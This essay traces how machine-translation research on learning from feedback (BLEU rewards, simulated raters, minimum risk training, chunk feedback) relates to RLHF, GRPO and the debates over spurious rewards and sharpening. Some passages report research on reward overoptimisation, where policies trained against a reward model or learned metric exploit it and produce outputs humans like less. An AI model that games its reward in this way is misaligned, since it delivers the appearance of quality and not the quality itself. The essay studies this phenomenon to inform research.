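The first factor penalises outputs shorter than the reference, because they could otherwise score well by leaving out anything doubtful. The 2016 thesis *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* describes BLEU as by far the most widely used metric in translation research. Developers had already tuned the older statistical systems to score well on such metrics, so optimising for BLEU was an established habit before anyone called it reinforcement learning.

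Feedback researchers also used BLEU as the reward and as a substitute for the person giving it. In its 2016 experiments, the Heidelberg group used it for both purposes and for the final score. In that setup, the most useful rater is one whose ratings match BLEU, and a person who notices something BLEU doesn't measure will look like a bad rater. The group still used automatic final scores in 2018. This may explain part of the gap between simulated and real star ratings at eBay, but not why the real ratings did no better than shuffled ones.

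A short example shows how far BLEU can differ from a reader's judgement. Suppose the reference is "the meeting was called off because of the storm". Google's researchers, who considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences, used a variant called GLEU as their reward. It counts all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of two ratios:

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{matching sequences}}{\text{sequences in the output}},\; \frac{\text{matching sequences}}{\text{sequences in the reference}}\right)$$

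The reference has nine words and therefore 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30 sequences.

| Output | Matching sequences | GLEU | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting was called because of the storm | 20 of 26 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| the storm forced them to cancel the meeting | 6 of 26 | 0.20 | 0 |

The higher-scoring output omits the word "off", so it means that the storm was the reason for holding a meeting. The other output is a good translation, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. If a system samples both and REINFORCE subtracts their average GLEU of 0.43, the wrong translation gets a reward of +0.23 and the right one gets −0.23, so training makes the wrong one more likely.

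Such accidents partly cancel out over a test set of thousands of sentences when two systems benefit from them about equally. They matter more in a reward, because training pushes the system towards anything that scores well, even by accident.

The references can make this worse. Translators often carry over the word order and sentence structure of the original language. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) warns that such references favour machine output in the same stilted style and penalise more natural translations.

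### Simulated raters with human faults

Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé and Jordan Boyd-Graber made the most careful attempt to simulate realistic feedback in their 2017 paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They took a BLEU score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each translation and distorted it in three ways before giving it to the system.

People use coarse scales, so the researchers rounded the score to one of $g+1$ levels:

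$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

With $g=5$, a score of 0.27 becomes 0.2, and with $g=1$ every score becomes 0 or 1. People are also inconsistent, so in another test the researchers drew the rating from a normal distribution centred on $s$. They took its spread from 7,200 sentences that several Mechanical Turk workers had rated. Those workers agreed fairly well about very good and very bad translations, but for a translation with an average of 50 out of 100, the standard deviation was about a third of the scale. Finally, some people are harsh and others generous, which the researchers imitated with a power:

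$$s' = s^{\rho}$$

A harsh rater with $\rho = 4$ turns 0.3 into 0.008, and a generous one with $\rho = 0.25$ turns it into 0.74.

The systems translated TED talks from German and Chinese into English. They learnt with an actor-critic method, a policy gradient method that uses a second network's reward predictions as the baseline. With undistorted scores, one pass over about 167,000 German sentences raised the average score of the sampled translations from 38.3 to 41.1. For Chinese, the average rose from 32.8 to 33.9.

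| Simulated fault | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Two levels | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| A fifth of the variance of real raters | None |
| The full variance of real raters | About 30 per cent smaller |
| Moderate harshness or generosity | At most 10 per cent smaller in most cases |
| Extreme harshness ($\rho = 4$) | Up to 35 per cent smaller |

These results suggested that even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would be enough to improve a translation system. A year later, a system learned nothing from eBay's five-star ratings. The simulation had missed the problem because all its ratings were based on BLEU. Rounding and skewing those ratings never reverses the order of two translations, and random noise averages out over many ratings. The simulated raters were not influenced by the product photograph, and none preferred a good paraphrase to a clumsy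 sentence that matched the reference.

The gains were also easier to get than they look, because more than 95 per cent of the sentences used for feedback had already appeared in supervised training. On unseen German talks, feedback raised BLEU by 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for another round of supervised training on reference translations. On unseen Chinese talks, the extra supervised training did better, raising BLEU by 1.2 points compared with 0.9 for feedback.

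Nguyen and colleagues used BLEU as a cheap substitute for expert judgement, which they named as the gold standard. They presented the simulation as a way to test the idea before paying for a full user study.

### What Google did when people disagreed with BLEU

Google had already tested the same kind of training with human judges. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a large recurrent network that its developers first trained on reference translations in the usual way and then refined with reinforcement learning. They used GLEU as the reward and its average over 15 sampled translations as the baseline. For English to French, the initial training took about six days on 96 graphics processors and the refinement another three days.

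Refinement raised the BLEU score of a single English-to-French system from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, it made almost no difference (24.67 before and 24.60 after). The company then combined eight English-to-French systems and asked bilingual people to rate the translations of 500 sentences from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect.

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
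| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the older system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU points from reinforcement learning would have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. The researchers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the improvement may have been too slight for people to notice, or BLEU didn't match what people perceive as quality. The experiment can't show which is correct. Part of the BLEU gain was also easy to get without reinforcement learning, by tuning two settings that discourage short and incomplete translations. On development data, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points when the system simply chose its most probable translation, but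 only 0.8 after the developers had tuned those settings.

Choshen and colleagues later found that a constant reward can raise BLEU just as much, which is another reason to doubt that such gains reflect better translation.

Google's next decision is the best evidence for this view. It left reinforcement learning out of the experiments on its much larger production data because it was unsure whether the method improved "the real translation quality or simply the BLEU metric". The company was already paying bilingual people to rate translations, and it had a working policy gradient method and one of the strongest translation systems of its time. It could have tried training a reward model on human ratings, but it used the ratings only for evaluation.

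This choice was sensible because Google's goal was better translation, and supervised training was already improving it so much that the company had little need for a difficult extra step. On the production data, the neural system without reinforcement learning closed between 58 and 87 per cent of the gap in human ratings between the old system and human translators, depending on the languages.

### How translation papers measured progress

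Google was unusual in having people judge translations at all. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8 per cent reported BLEU, and 74.3 per cent reported no other metric and no human evaluation. The share relying on BLEU alone was 82.1 per cent in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI was paying people to compare summaries.

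Better metrics than BLEU existed. Researchers proposed at least 108 metrics during the decade, but 89 per cent never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences apart from the one that introduced them. Marie and colleagues think that researchers kept using BLEU because they could compare results with earlier papers and believed they knew what a one-point difference meant. Reviewers sometimes enforced the habit. In 2017, one reviewer for a leading conference was suspicious of a paper because it reported a rival metric without BLEU.

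A one-point lead in BLEU did not reliably show that a system was better. In the 2020 WMT competition, the best Japanese–English system by BLEU was 1.1 points ahead of the next, a difference that most papers would have treated as a clear improvement. Human judges preferred the second system, and chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters, also scored it higher. Comparisons of BLEU scores between papers were also unreliable, since converting all text to lower case raised the second system's score from 25.5 to 26.9.

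Translation researchers knew about many of these faults. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) observes that developers, especially academics, had kept BLEU as their main measure despite its well-known problems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) identifies another reason they may have had too much confidence in it. The usual test of a metric is whether its scores correlate with human ratings across a set of systems. If one of those systems is terrible, almost any metric will rank it last, and the correlation will look high even when the metric can't distinguish between the good systems.

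In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) drew a stronger conclusion, that relying only on BLEU had held back better models and led to bad decisions about which systems to release. They based this on what they believed was the largest collection of human judgements reported so far. The finding comes close to supporting this view, but a field could choose the wrong translation systems and still find the assistant recipe.

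### Summaries trained on preferences instead of overlap

Summarisation researchers had ROUGE, a metric that, like BLEU, counts words shared with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation partly because they thought nobody could measure a summary's quality properly without human judgement. Their project therefore shows what happened when researchers working on a task similar to translation stopped trusting word overlap as a measure of quality.

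They tested how often various measures ranked two summaries in the same order as a labeller did. In the comparisons below, both summaries came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, and random guessing would match the labeller half the time.

| Predictor of a labeller's choice | Supervised model's summaries | Feedback-trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Length of the summary | 57% | 56% |
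| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 70% | 62% |
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |

ROUGE was no more useful than length for judging the supervised model's summaries, and useless for judging the better model's. The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. It could also detect errors that barely change the word count. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher about 97 per cent of the time.

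To compare the two measures as targets, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. This is a mild form of optimisation that needs no further training. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the original model has an exact value for $N$ samples:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For 2,048 samples it is only 6.6. Even so, selecting by ROUGE soon stopped improving the summaries and then made them worse. Selecting by a reward model helped for longer and reached a substantially higher level of human preference.

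Perhaps the most telling result is that the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, even though people preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to those of a much larger supervised model. A group that evaluated this project with automatic metrics, as in most translation papers, would have concluded that human feedback made the models worse.

The reference texts can also be flawed. Labellers rated the reference summaries of news articles 5.54 out of 7 on average, but rated the first three sentences of the articles 6.23. When the researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, they found that 13 of the references omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Training a system for overlap with these references would reward the same faults.

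A learned reward is still an imperfect measure, however. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One of these over-trained policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models.

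ROUGE fails in the same way, but sooner. Replacing an overlap score with a reward model therefore let OpenAI optimise further before the measure became unreliable, and the researchers used human evaluation to decide where to stop. Google had used human evaluation for the same purpose in 2016, but had no better reward to switch to.

### From one domain to many kinds of request

Better measures of quality would have improved translation systems but not turned them into assistants. In their feedback experiments, translation researchers adapted a system trained on one kind of text to another, such as product titles or TED talks. The summarisation project was just as narrow, and about two thirds of its Reddit posts asked for or discussed relationship advice. OpenAI departed from this pattern with InstructGPT, which it trained on requests from its customers.

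| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Summarising, the subject of the 2020 project, made up about one request in 24. Translation had no category of its own. To keep the collection varied, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and accepted at most 200 requests from each customer. They tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training.

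Labellers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time over GPT-3, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Labellers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, so the models had learnt more than the tastes of the labellers who trained them.

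Breadth alone does not explain this, because other researchers had also started training one model on many tasks. FLAN and T0, two collections released in 2021, combined many public datasets and added written instructions to each. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the largest GPT-3 on each collection, using about a million examples each time. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than a copy of GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 of the labellers' demonstrations.

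Ouyang and colleagues' explanation links the focus on metrics to the focus on single tasks. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and questions with a known answer. Those tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. No reference text exists for "five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for my career", so a metric based on overlap would be of little use in judging the answer. Researchers who need a metric for every task will tend to leave such requests out, however many tasks they include.

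The comparison favoured InstructGPT, since its training and test requests came from the same service. The researchers partly addressed this by testing on requests that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3, and the results were similar. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French–English translation, until the team mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. A translation group that had found the assistant recipe and checked it on its usual test set might have considered it a step backwards.

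### What metrics made possible

An automatic score like BLEU had real advantages, though critics can make its popularity sound like laziness. Once a reference translation exists, scoring an output takes almost no time or money, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Marie and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and accept BLEU as a valid measure when researchers use it properly. Few groups could have paid labellers to judge every new idea. The large improvements in translation during the 2010s happened while nearly everyone was using BLEU.

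OpenAI also depended on automatic scores. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to choose between versions of the supervised model and to pick the winner when two researchers competed to write the best prompt for GPT-3. A reward model is a learned metric, and the Heidelberg group had one in 2018, so both lines of work used learned metrics. Unlike most translation groups, OpenAI had people judge the final result.

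The criticism that researchers ignored people's judgements fits dialogue research poorly. Jaques and colleagues used people's ratings to evaluate their chatbots. Even in translation, WMT held a human evaluation every year. In summarisation, Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries in 2019, a year before OpenAI's summarisation paper. According to Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a system trained on the ROUGE metric. The project had replaced the metric with human ratings in training, but it still produced a system for a single task, summarising news.

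More recently, translation researchers have recommended their evaluation practices to language model developers. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, argue that tests of multilingual models lack standards that translation research took decades to develop. Most of the test sets they surveyed had fewer than 500 prompts per language, whereas translation tests usually have over 1,000. They compared two small open models, Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5, on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Aya Expanse won clearly on average, but in Chinese even 300 prompts were too few to establish a difference. When they translated prompts into another language and back, Aya Expanse's average lead in win rate over a third model, Gemma 2, grew from 0.18 to 0.32, so a developer who tested only on translated prompts would have overestimated its advantage.

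They also point out that developers now use language models to supply preferences in both training and evaluation. This recreates the problem with BLEU, because a model trained to score well with an automatic judge may then be evaluated by a similar one. Translation research had bad habits, but the large laboratories' success did not come from generally stricter evaluation.

### A different goal or only different means?

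Nguyen and colleagues wanted the same thing as OpenAI and used BLEU because they couldn't afford human raters. The same is largely true of the Heidelberg group, who moved from simulated ratings to real ones as soon as they could. For both, BLEU was a temporary substitute. It probably made human feedback look less valuable than it was, but replacing it would still have left them working on translation. Böhm and colleagues' news summariser shows how far better means could take a group whose goal was a single task.

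The goals did differ in scope. Translation researchers wanted better translations, and feedback was one of several ways to get them. OpenAI's researchers were studying the feedback method itself, and the task was almost incidental. Stiennon and colleagues write that they were motivated partly by long-term concerns about AI systems pursuing the wrong aims, and that they picked summarisation to make progress in the short term. They listed dialogue and translation among the tasks others could apply the method to. Their aim gave them a reason to try new tasks after succeeding at one, a reason that translation researchers didn't have. Google's decision in 2016 makes sense in the same way, since reinforcement learning had failed to improve the one thing the company was using it for.

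This view explains the difference between rich companies better than money does, but it isn't a complete explanation, because the choice of goal depended partly on the models available. User demand didn't settle the choice of goal either, even once GPT-3 existed. GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had to ask labellers to write some before they could train the first version of InstructGPT.

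## Earlier findings and methods that came back after 2022

Several methods and warnings from the early research returned after large language models made learning from feedback a busy field. Some later researchers cited the older papers, while others apparently reached the same ideas without knowing about them. A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of the early work, but it gives some indication of how much that work influenced them.

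### REINFORCE with several samples

PPO, the algorithm in the third step of the assistant recipe, came from research on games and robots. It treats every token as a separate action and trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Developers may need to keep four models in memory: the policy, the frozen model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic.

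Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that most of this was unnecessary. The reward model scores only finished answers, so they treated the whole answer as one action, which is the bandit problem that Heidelberg had posed for translation in 2016. They then used REINFORCE with $k$ sampled answers per prompt, and took the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one:

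$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first is compared with the average of the other three, which is 0.4, so it counts as 0.4 better than expected. This "leave-one-out" method, RLOO, dates from 2019. With $k$ answers, it gives $k/(k-1)$ times the result of subtracting the whole group's average. Google's translation system had subtracted the average of 15 samples in 2016.

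The researchers tested the methods on OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, using two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows how often GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the trained model's output to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Replies (Pythia) | Replies (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
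| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, one sample | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The last column probably makes PPO look weaker than it is. PPO's replies there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that the PPO run was badly tuned. The three-point gap between PPO and ordinary REINFORCE on summaries is easier to believe, and even if the two had tied, REINFORCE would be preferable because it needs fewer models.

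Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the result to the starting model. Earlier reports that REINFORCE was too noisy for text came from systems with random or weak initialization. A pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are steadier. Choshen and colleagues had considered this concentration an obstacle in translation, because a model that rarely samples anything new has little to learn from. Both views can be right, because concentration reduces both noise and exploration.

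*Back to Basics* clearly continues the earlier work. It cites the 2017 Heidelberg and Maryland translation papers for the bandit formulation, and Julia Kreutzer is one of its authors. It also supports the weak-model view's prediction that the old algorithms should work on a strong model. But the summary experiment used about 93,000 comparisons, so part of the success came from better feedback.

### Minimum risk training and GRPO

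The most popular successor to PPO closely resembles another old translation method. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled several translations of a sentence and minimised their expected error. With rewards in place of errors, the objective to maximise is

$$\sum_{i} Q(y_i)\,r_i, \qquad Q(y_i)=\frac{P(y_i\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j P(y_j\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

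where $P$ is the model's probability for a translation and the sums run over the sampled candidates. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much more weight likely candidates get. Differentiating shows how hard training pushes each candidate's log-probability up or down. Leaving out a factor of $\alpha$ that all candidates share, the push is

$$w_i = Q(y_i)\,\big(r_i-\bar r_Q\big), \qquad \bar r_Q=\sum_j Q(y_j)\,r_j$$

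Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on mathematical reasoning. It gives each answer in a sampled group the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then averages over the $G$ answers, so each answer's update has weight $\hat A_i/G$. This formula leaves out the KL penalty, an adjustment for length, and the limits GRPO takes from PPO on how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

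Suppose a model samples four translations of a sentence. Their rewards average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.224.

| Translation | Reward | Model's probability | Minimum risk, $\alpha=1$ | Minimum risk, $\alpha=0.005$ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.01 | +0.010 | +0.075 | +0.335 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.04 | +0.022 | +0.025 | +0.112 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | +0.030 | −0.025 | −0.112 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.062 | −0.075 | −0.335 |

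With $\alpha=1$, the mediocre translation C gets the strongest upward push because the model already gives it a high probability, and the best translation gets the weakest. Translation researchers used a much smaller value. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) follows Shen and colleagues in setting $\alpha$ to 0.005, which makes the four candidates count almost equally. The pushes then differ from GRPO's only by a factor of about 4.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

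That division is the main difference between the two methods. If the four rewards were 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, minimum risk training would hardly change the model, but GRPO would raise the probability of the best translation almost as strongly as before (+0.316). This helps if such small differences are real but does harm if they are noise. Shen and colleagues also included the human reference translation among the candidates, whereas GRPO uses only the model's own answers. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's successful 2021 version was closer to GRPO in that it left out the references.

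DeepSeek's researchers reached their method by removing the critic from PPO to save memory. They cite neither Shen and colleagues' paper nor the 1992 paper that introduced REINFORCE. They seem to have rediscovered the idea independently, which was easier because averaging over a group is an obvious replacement for a critic.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2019, Choshen and colleagues found that a constant reward improved a translation system as much as an informative one did. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported a similar result in mathematics, with much larger gains. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Rewards assigned at random raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers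 added 21.2 points, according to early figures in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the researchers. Random and incorrect rewards often failed to improve other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues attributed this to the limits on updates that GRPO takes from PPO. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, an update stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, 1.08, but it can reach the lower one, 0.72. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does often. Qwen often wrote out solutions as computer code without running it, and its answers were more likely to be correct when it did. The share of answers written this way rose from 65 per cent to over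 90 per cent.

The "peakiness" that Choshen and colleagues described had a similar effect but a different cause, the small number of samples. In both cases, uninformative updates made common outputs more common, and the score rose because those outputs happened to be better.

Critics soon disputed both the size of the gain and its cause. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in this and similar papers with official or standardised results and found that the papers' scores were too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives 49.4 per cent for the paper's starting score and 64.3 per cent for the comparison result. If the higher figure is the fair starting point, random rewards added only 6 or 7 points to what the model could already do with a suitable prompt.

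*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model may also have seen the test problems during training, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, gives the key figures. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

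*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias is too small to teach a model anything. It attributes the effect to the model's strength instead. Training on random rewards does less damage to a model that is usually right, because the model produces few wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. It applied reinforcement learning to copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different stages of its training. The experiment used freshly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. "Mid-training" in the table is a later stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text.

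| Copy of the model | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | – | +26.8 |

The last figure is an average of eight runs that varied widely. Four of them produced most of the gain, reaching between 59 and 77.5 per cent. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain.

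In another test, Mao and colleagues trained the last two copies in the table on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy gained more on average, whichever of the two had written the answers (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9). Because the answers were the same, the difference must come from the copy being trained. The prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. With random tokens alone, no run rose above 23 per cent.

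These results support the weak-model view because they show that a model's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to how much it will gain from it. Two copies of OLMo 2 each solved 3.5 per cent of the problems, but after training with correct rewards, the first reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the second reached 55 per cent. A feedback experiment on a model like the first could have failed for reasons that no test of its starting ability would reveal.

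Mao and colleagues review the debate at length without citing Choshen and colleagues, so the puzzle seems to have been rediscovered. *Spurious Rewards* recommends running an uninformative reward as a control, which Kreutzer and colleagues had already done at eBay by shuffling the star ratings.

### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model

Choshen and colleagues had also concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where a system was already nearly right. Researchers now debate the same point under the name "sharpening", the idea that training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce but does not extend what it can do.

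The usual test compares success at the first attempt with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *DeepSeekMath* includes an early version, in which GRPO improved the model's majority-vote answers but not its pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied the test more widely. When $k$ reached the hundreds, the base model scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

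Later work also offers evidence for sharpening. In a small test, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a Qwen model got right only after training and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model completes eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. By that standard, training mostly made models finish in time and answer more reliably, and rarely let them solve something new.

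Several studies disagree:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026), on a model with a trillion parameters, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept improving.
- *KARL* (2026) trained agents to find and use information. The best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of 16 by the base model.
- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar so that the researchers knew what the model had seen. On the hardest problems the base model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model later solved them within 16.

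The two sides differ more in their wording than in their evidence. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 170,000 attempts, so a thousand attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will find the solution 35 per cent of the time. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the model now finds a solution that the base model almost never produced. The grammar study describes a similar process, in which training first strengthens simple steps and then combines them into procedures.

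Earlier training also affects whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to copies of a model from pretraining, and both first-attempt accuracy and pass@32 rose. When they first trained the model on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it, they suspect because there was little left to discover. The translation dispute had also depended on whether the system had already trained on the sentences used for reinforcement learning.

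This research seems to have grown out of work on reasoning rather than translation. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, does not cite Choshen and colleagues. The 2019 warning was about right for many ordinary training runs but too pessimistic as a general rule.

### Feedback on parts of an answer

A single score for a whole output doesn't show which part was good. In one example, a translation system turned the German for "The crisis is over" into "The crisis is above all". A low rating makes all five words less likely, though the first three are right.

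Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that users highlight the correct parts of a translation. They worked at eBay, and two of them had taken part in the star-rating study. Their training objective is ordinary imitation of the system's own output, but with a weight for each word:

$$\sum_{i} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x)$$

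The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. Nobody had collected such highlights from people, so the researchers simulated them by finding the longest run of words that a translation shared with the reference. They started with systems trained on other kinds of text.

| Training | German to English (BLEU) | English to Spanish (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 30.6 | 32.7 |
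| Its own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Marked chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |

For the Spanish product texts, marking chunks did 2.6 points better than scoring whole sentences. The second row shows another gain without information, since every word there has a weight of 1, and this gain accounts for 2.9 of the 6.1 points that the chunk method added.

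Missing correct words did less harm than highlighting wrong ones. The Spanish score did not fall when the simulated user missed a quarter of the correct words. It fell to 38.1 when a tenth of the highlighted words were wrong, and to 35.6, the same as with no feedback, when half were wrong. Real users might have made either kind of error. The researchers hoped that highlighting would be more intuitive than giving a star rating, but they did not test it on customers. Like Nguyen and colleagues' simulated ratings, the simulated highlights used a match with the reference in place of a person's opinion.

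The idea became more useful with longer outputs, where one score has to cover hundreds of words. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had people mark the faulty passages in long answers to questions, trained separate reward models for different kinds of error, and used them to reward an answer segment by segment. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a model trained on whole-answer preferences. *DeepSeekMath* similarly uses a reward model to score every step of a mathematical solution, which worked better than scoring only the whole answer. Each token gets the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Language models can also supply detailed feedback. According to Mao and colleagues, work from 2024 turned a model's written criticism into rewards for single tokens or passages, which made learning faster and the final results better.

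*MT-RewardTree* (2025), a framework for building reward models for translation, cites the eBay paper. *DeepSeekMath* does not cite it, and its step-by-step rewards come from earlier work on checking mathematical solutions. Those rewards resemble chunk feedback only in assigning credit to smaller parts of the output.

Corrections give even more detail. Petrushkov and colleagues accepted that training on corrected translations brings larger improvements than training on ratings, but they thought correcting translations demanded too much effort and skill from users. Dialogue researchers never really stopped using corrections. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, used them for the self-feeding chatbot of 2019 and again in the 2022 comparison of feedback types.

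### Preference training in translation since 2023

Translation researchers quickly took up the newer methods, though in one case the older objective, minimum risk training, came first. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used it to train translation systems to score as highly as possible on learned metrics, in order to find the metrics' faults. It found outputs that BLEURT scored highly regardless of the correct translation. A metric that agrees well with human judges on ordinary translations can therefore be dangerous to use as a reward.

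In January 2024 Haoran Xu and colleagues introduced contrastive preference optimisation, a method related to direct preference optimisation. For each sentence they took the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by their own 13-billion-parameter model. Automatic scorers picked the best and worst of the three, and the researchers trained their model to prefer the best to the worst. Trained on only about 22,000 sentence pairs, the model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of recent WMT competitions on automatic metrics. Part of the reason is that the human reference was often not the best of the three, so imitating references had limited the model's quality. Experiments with a reward model by He and colleagues, published the same month, produced large gains in translation into English but not out of it.

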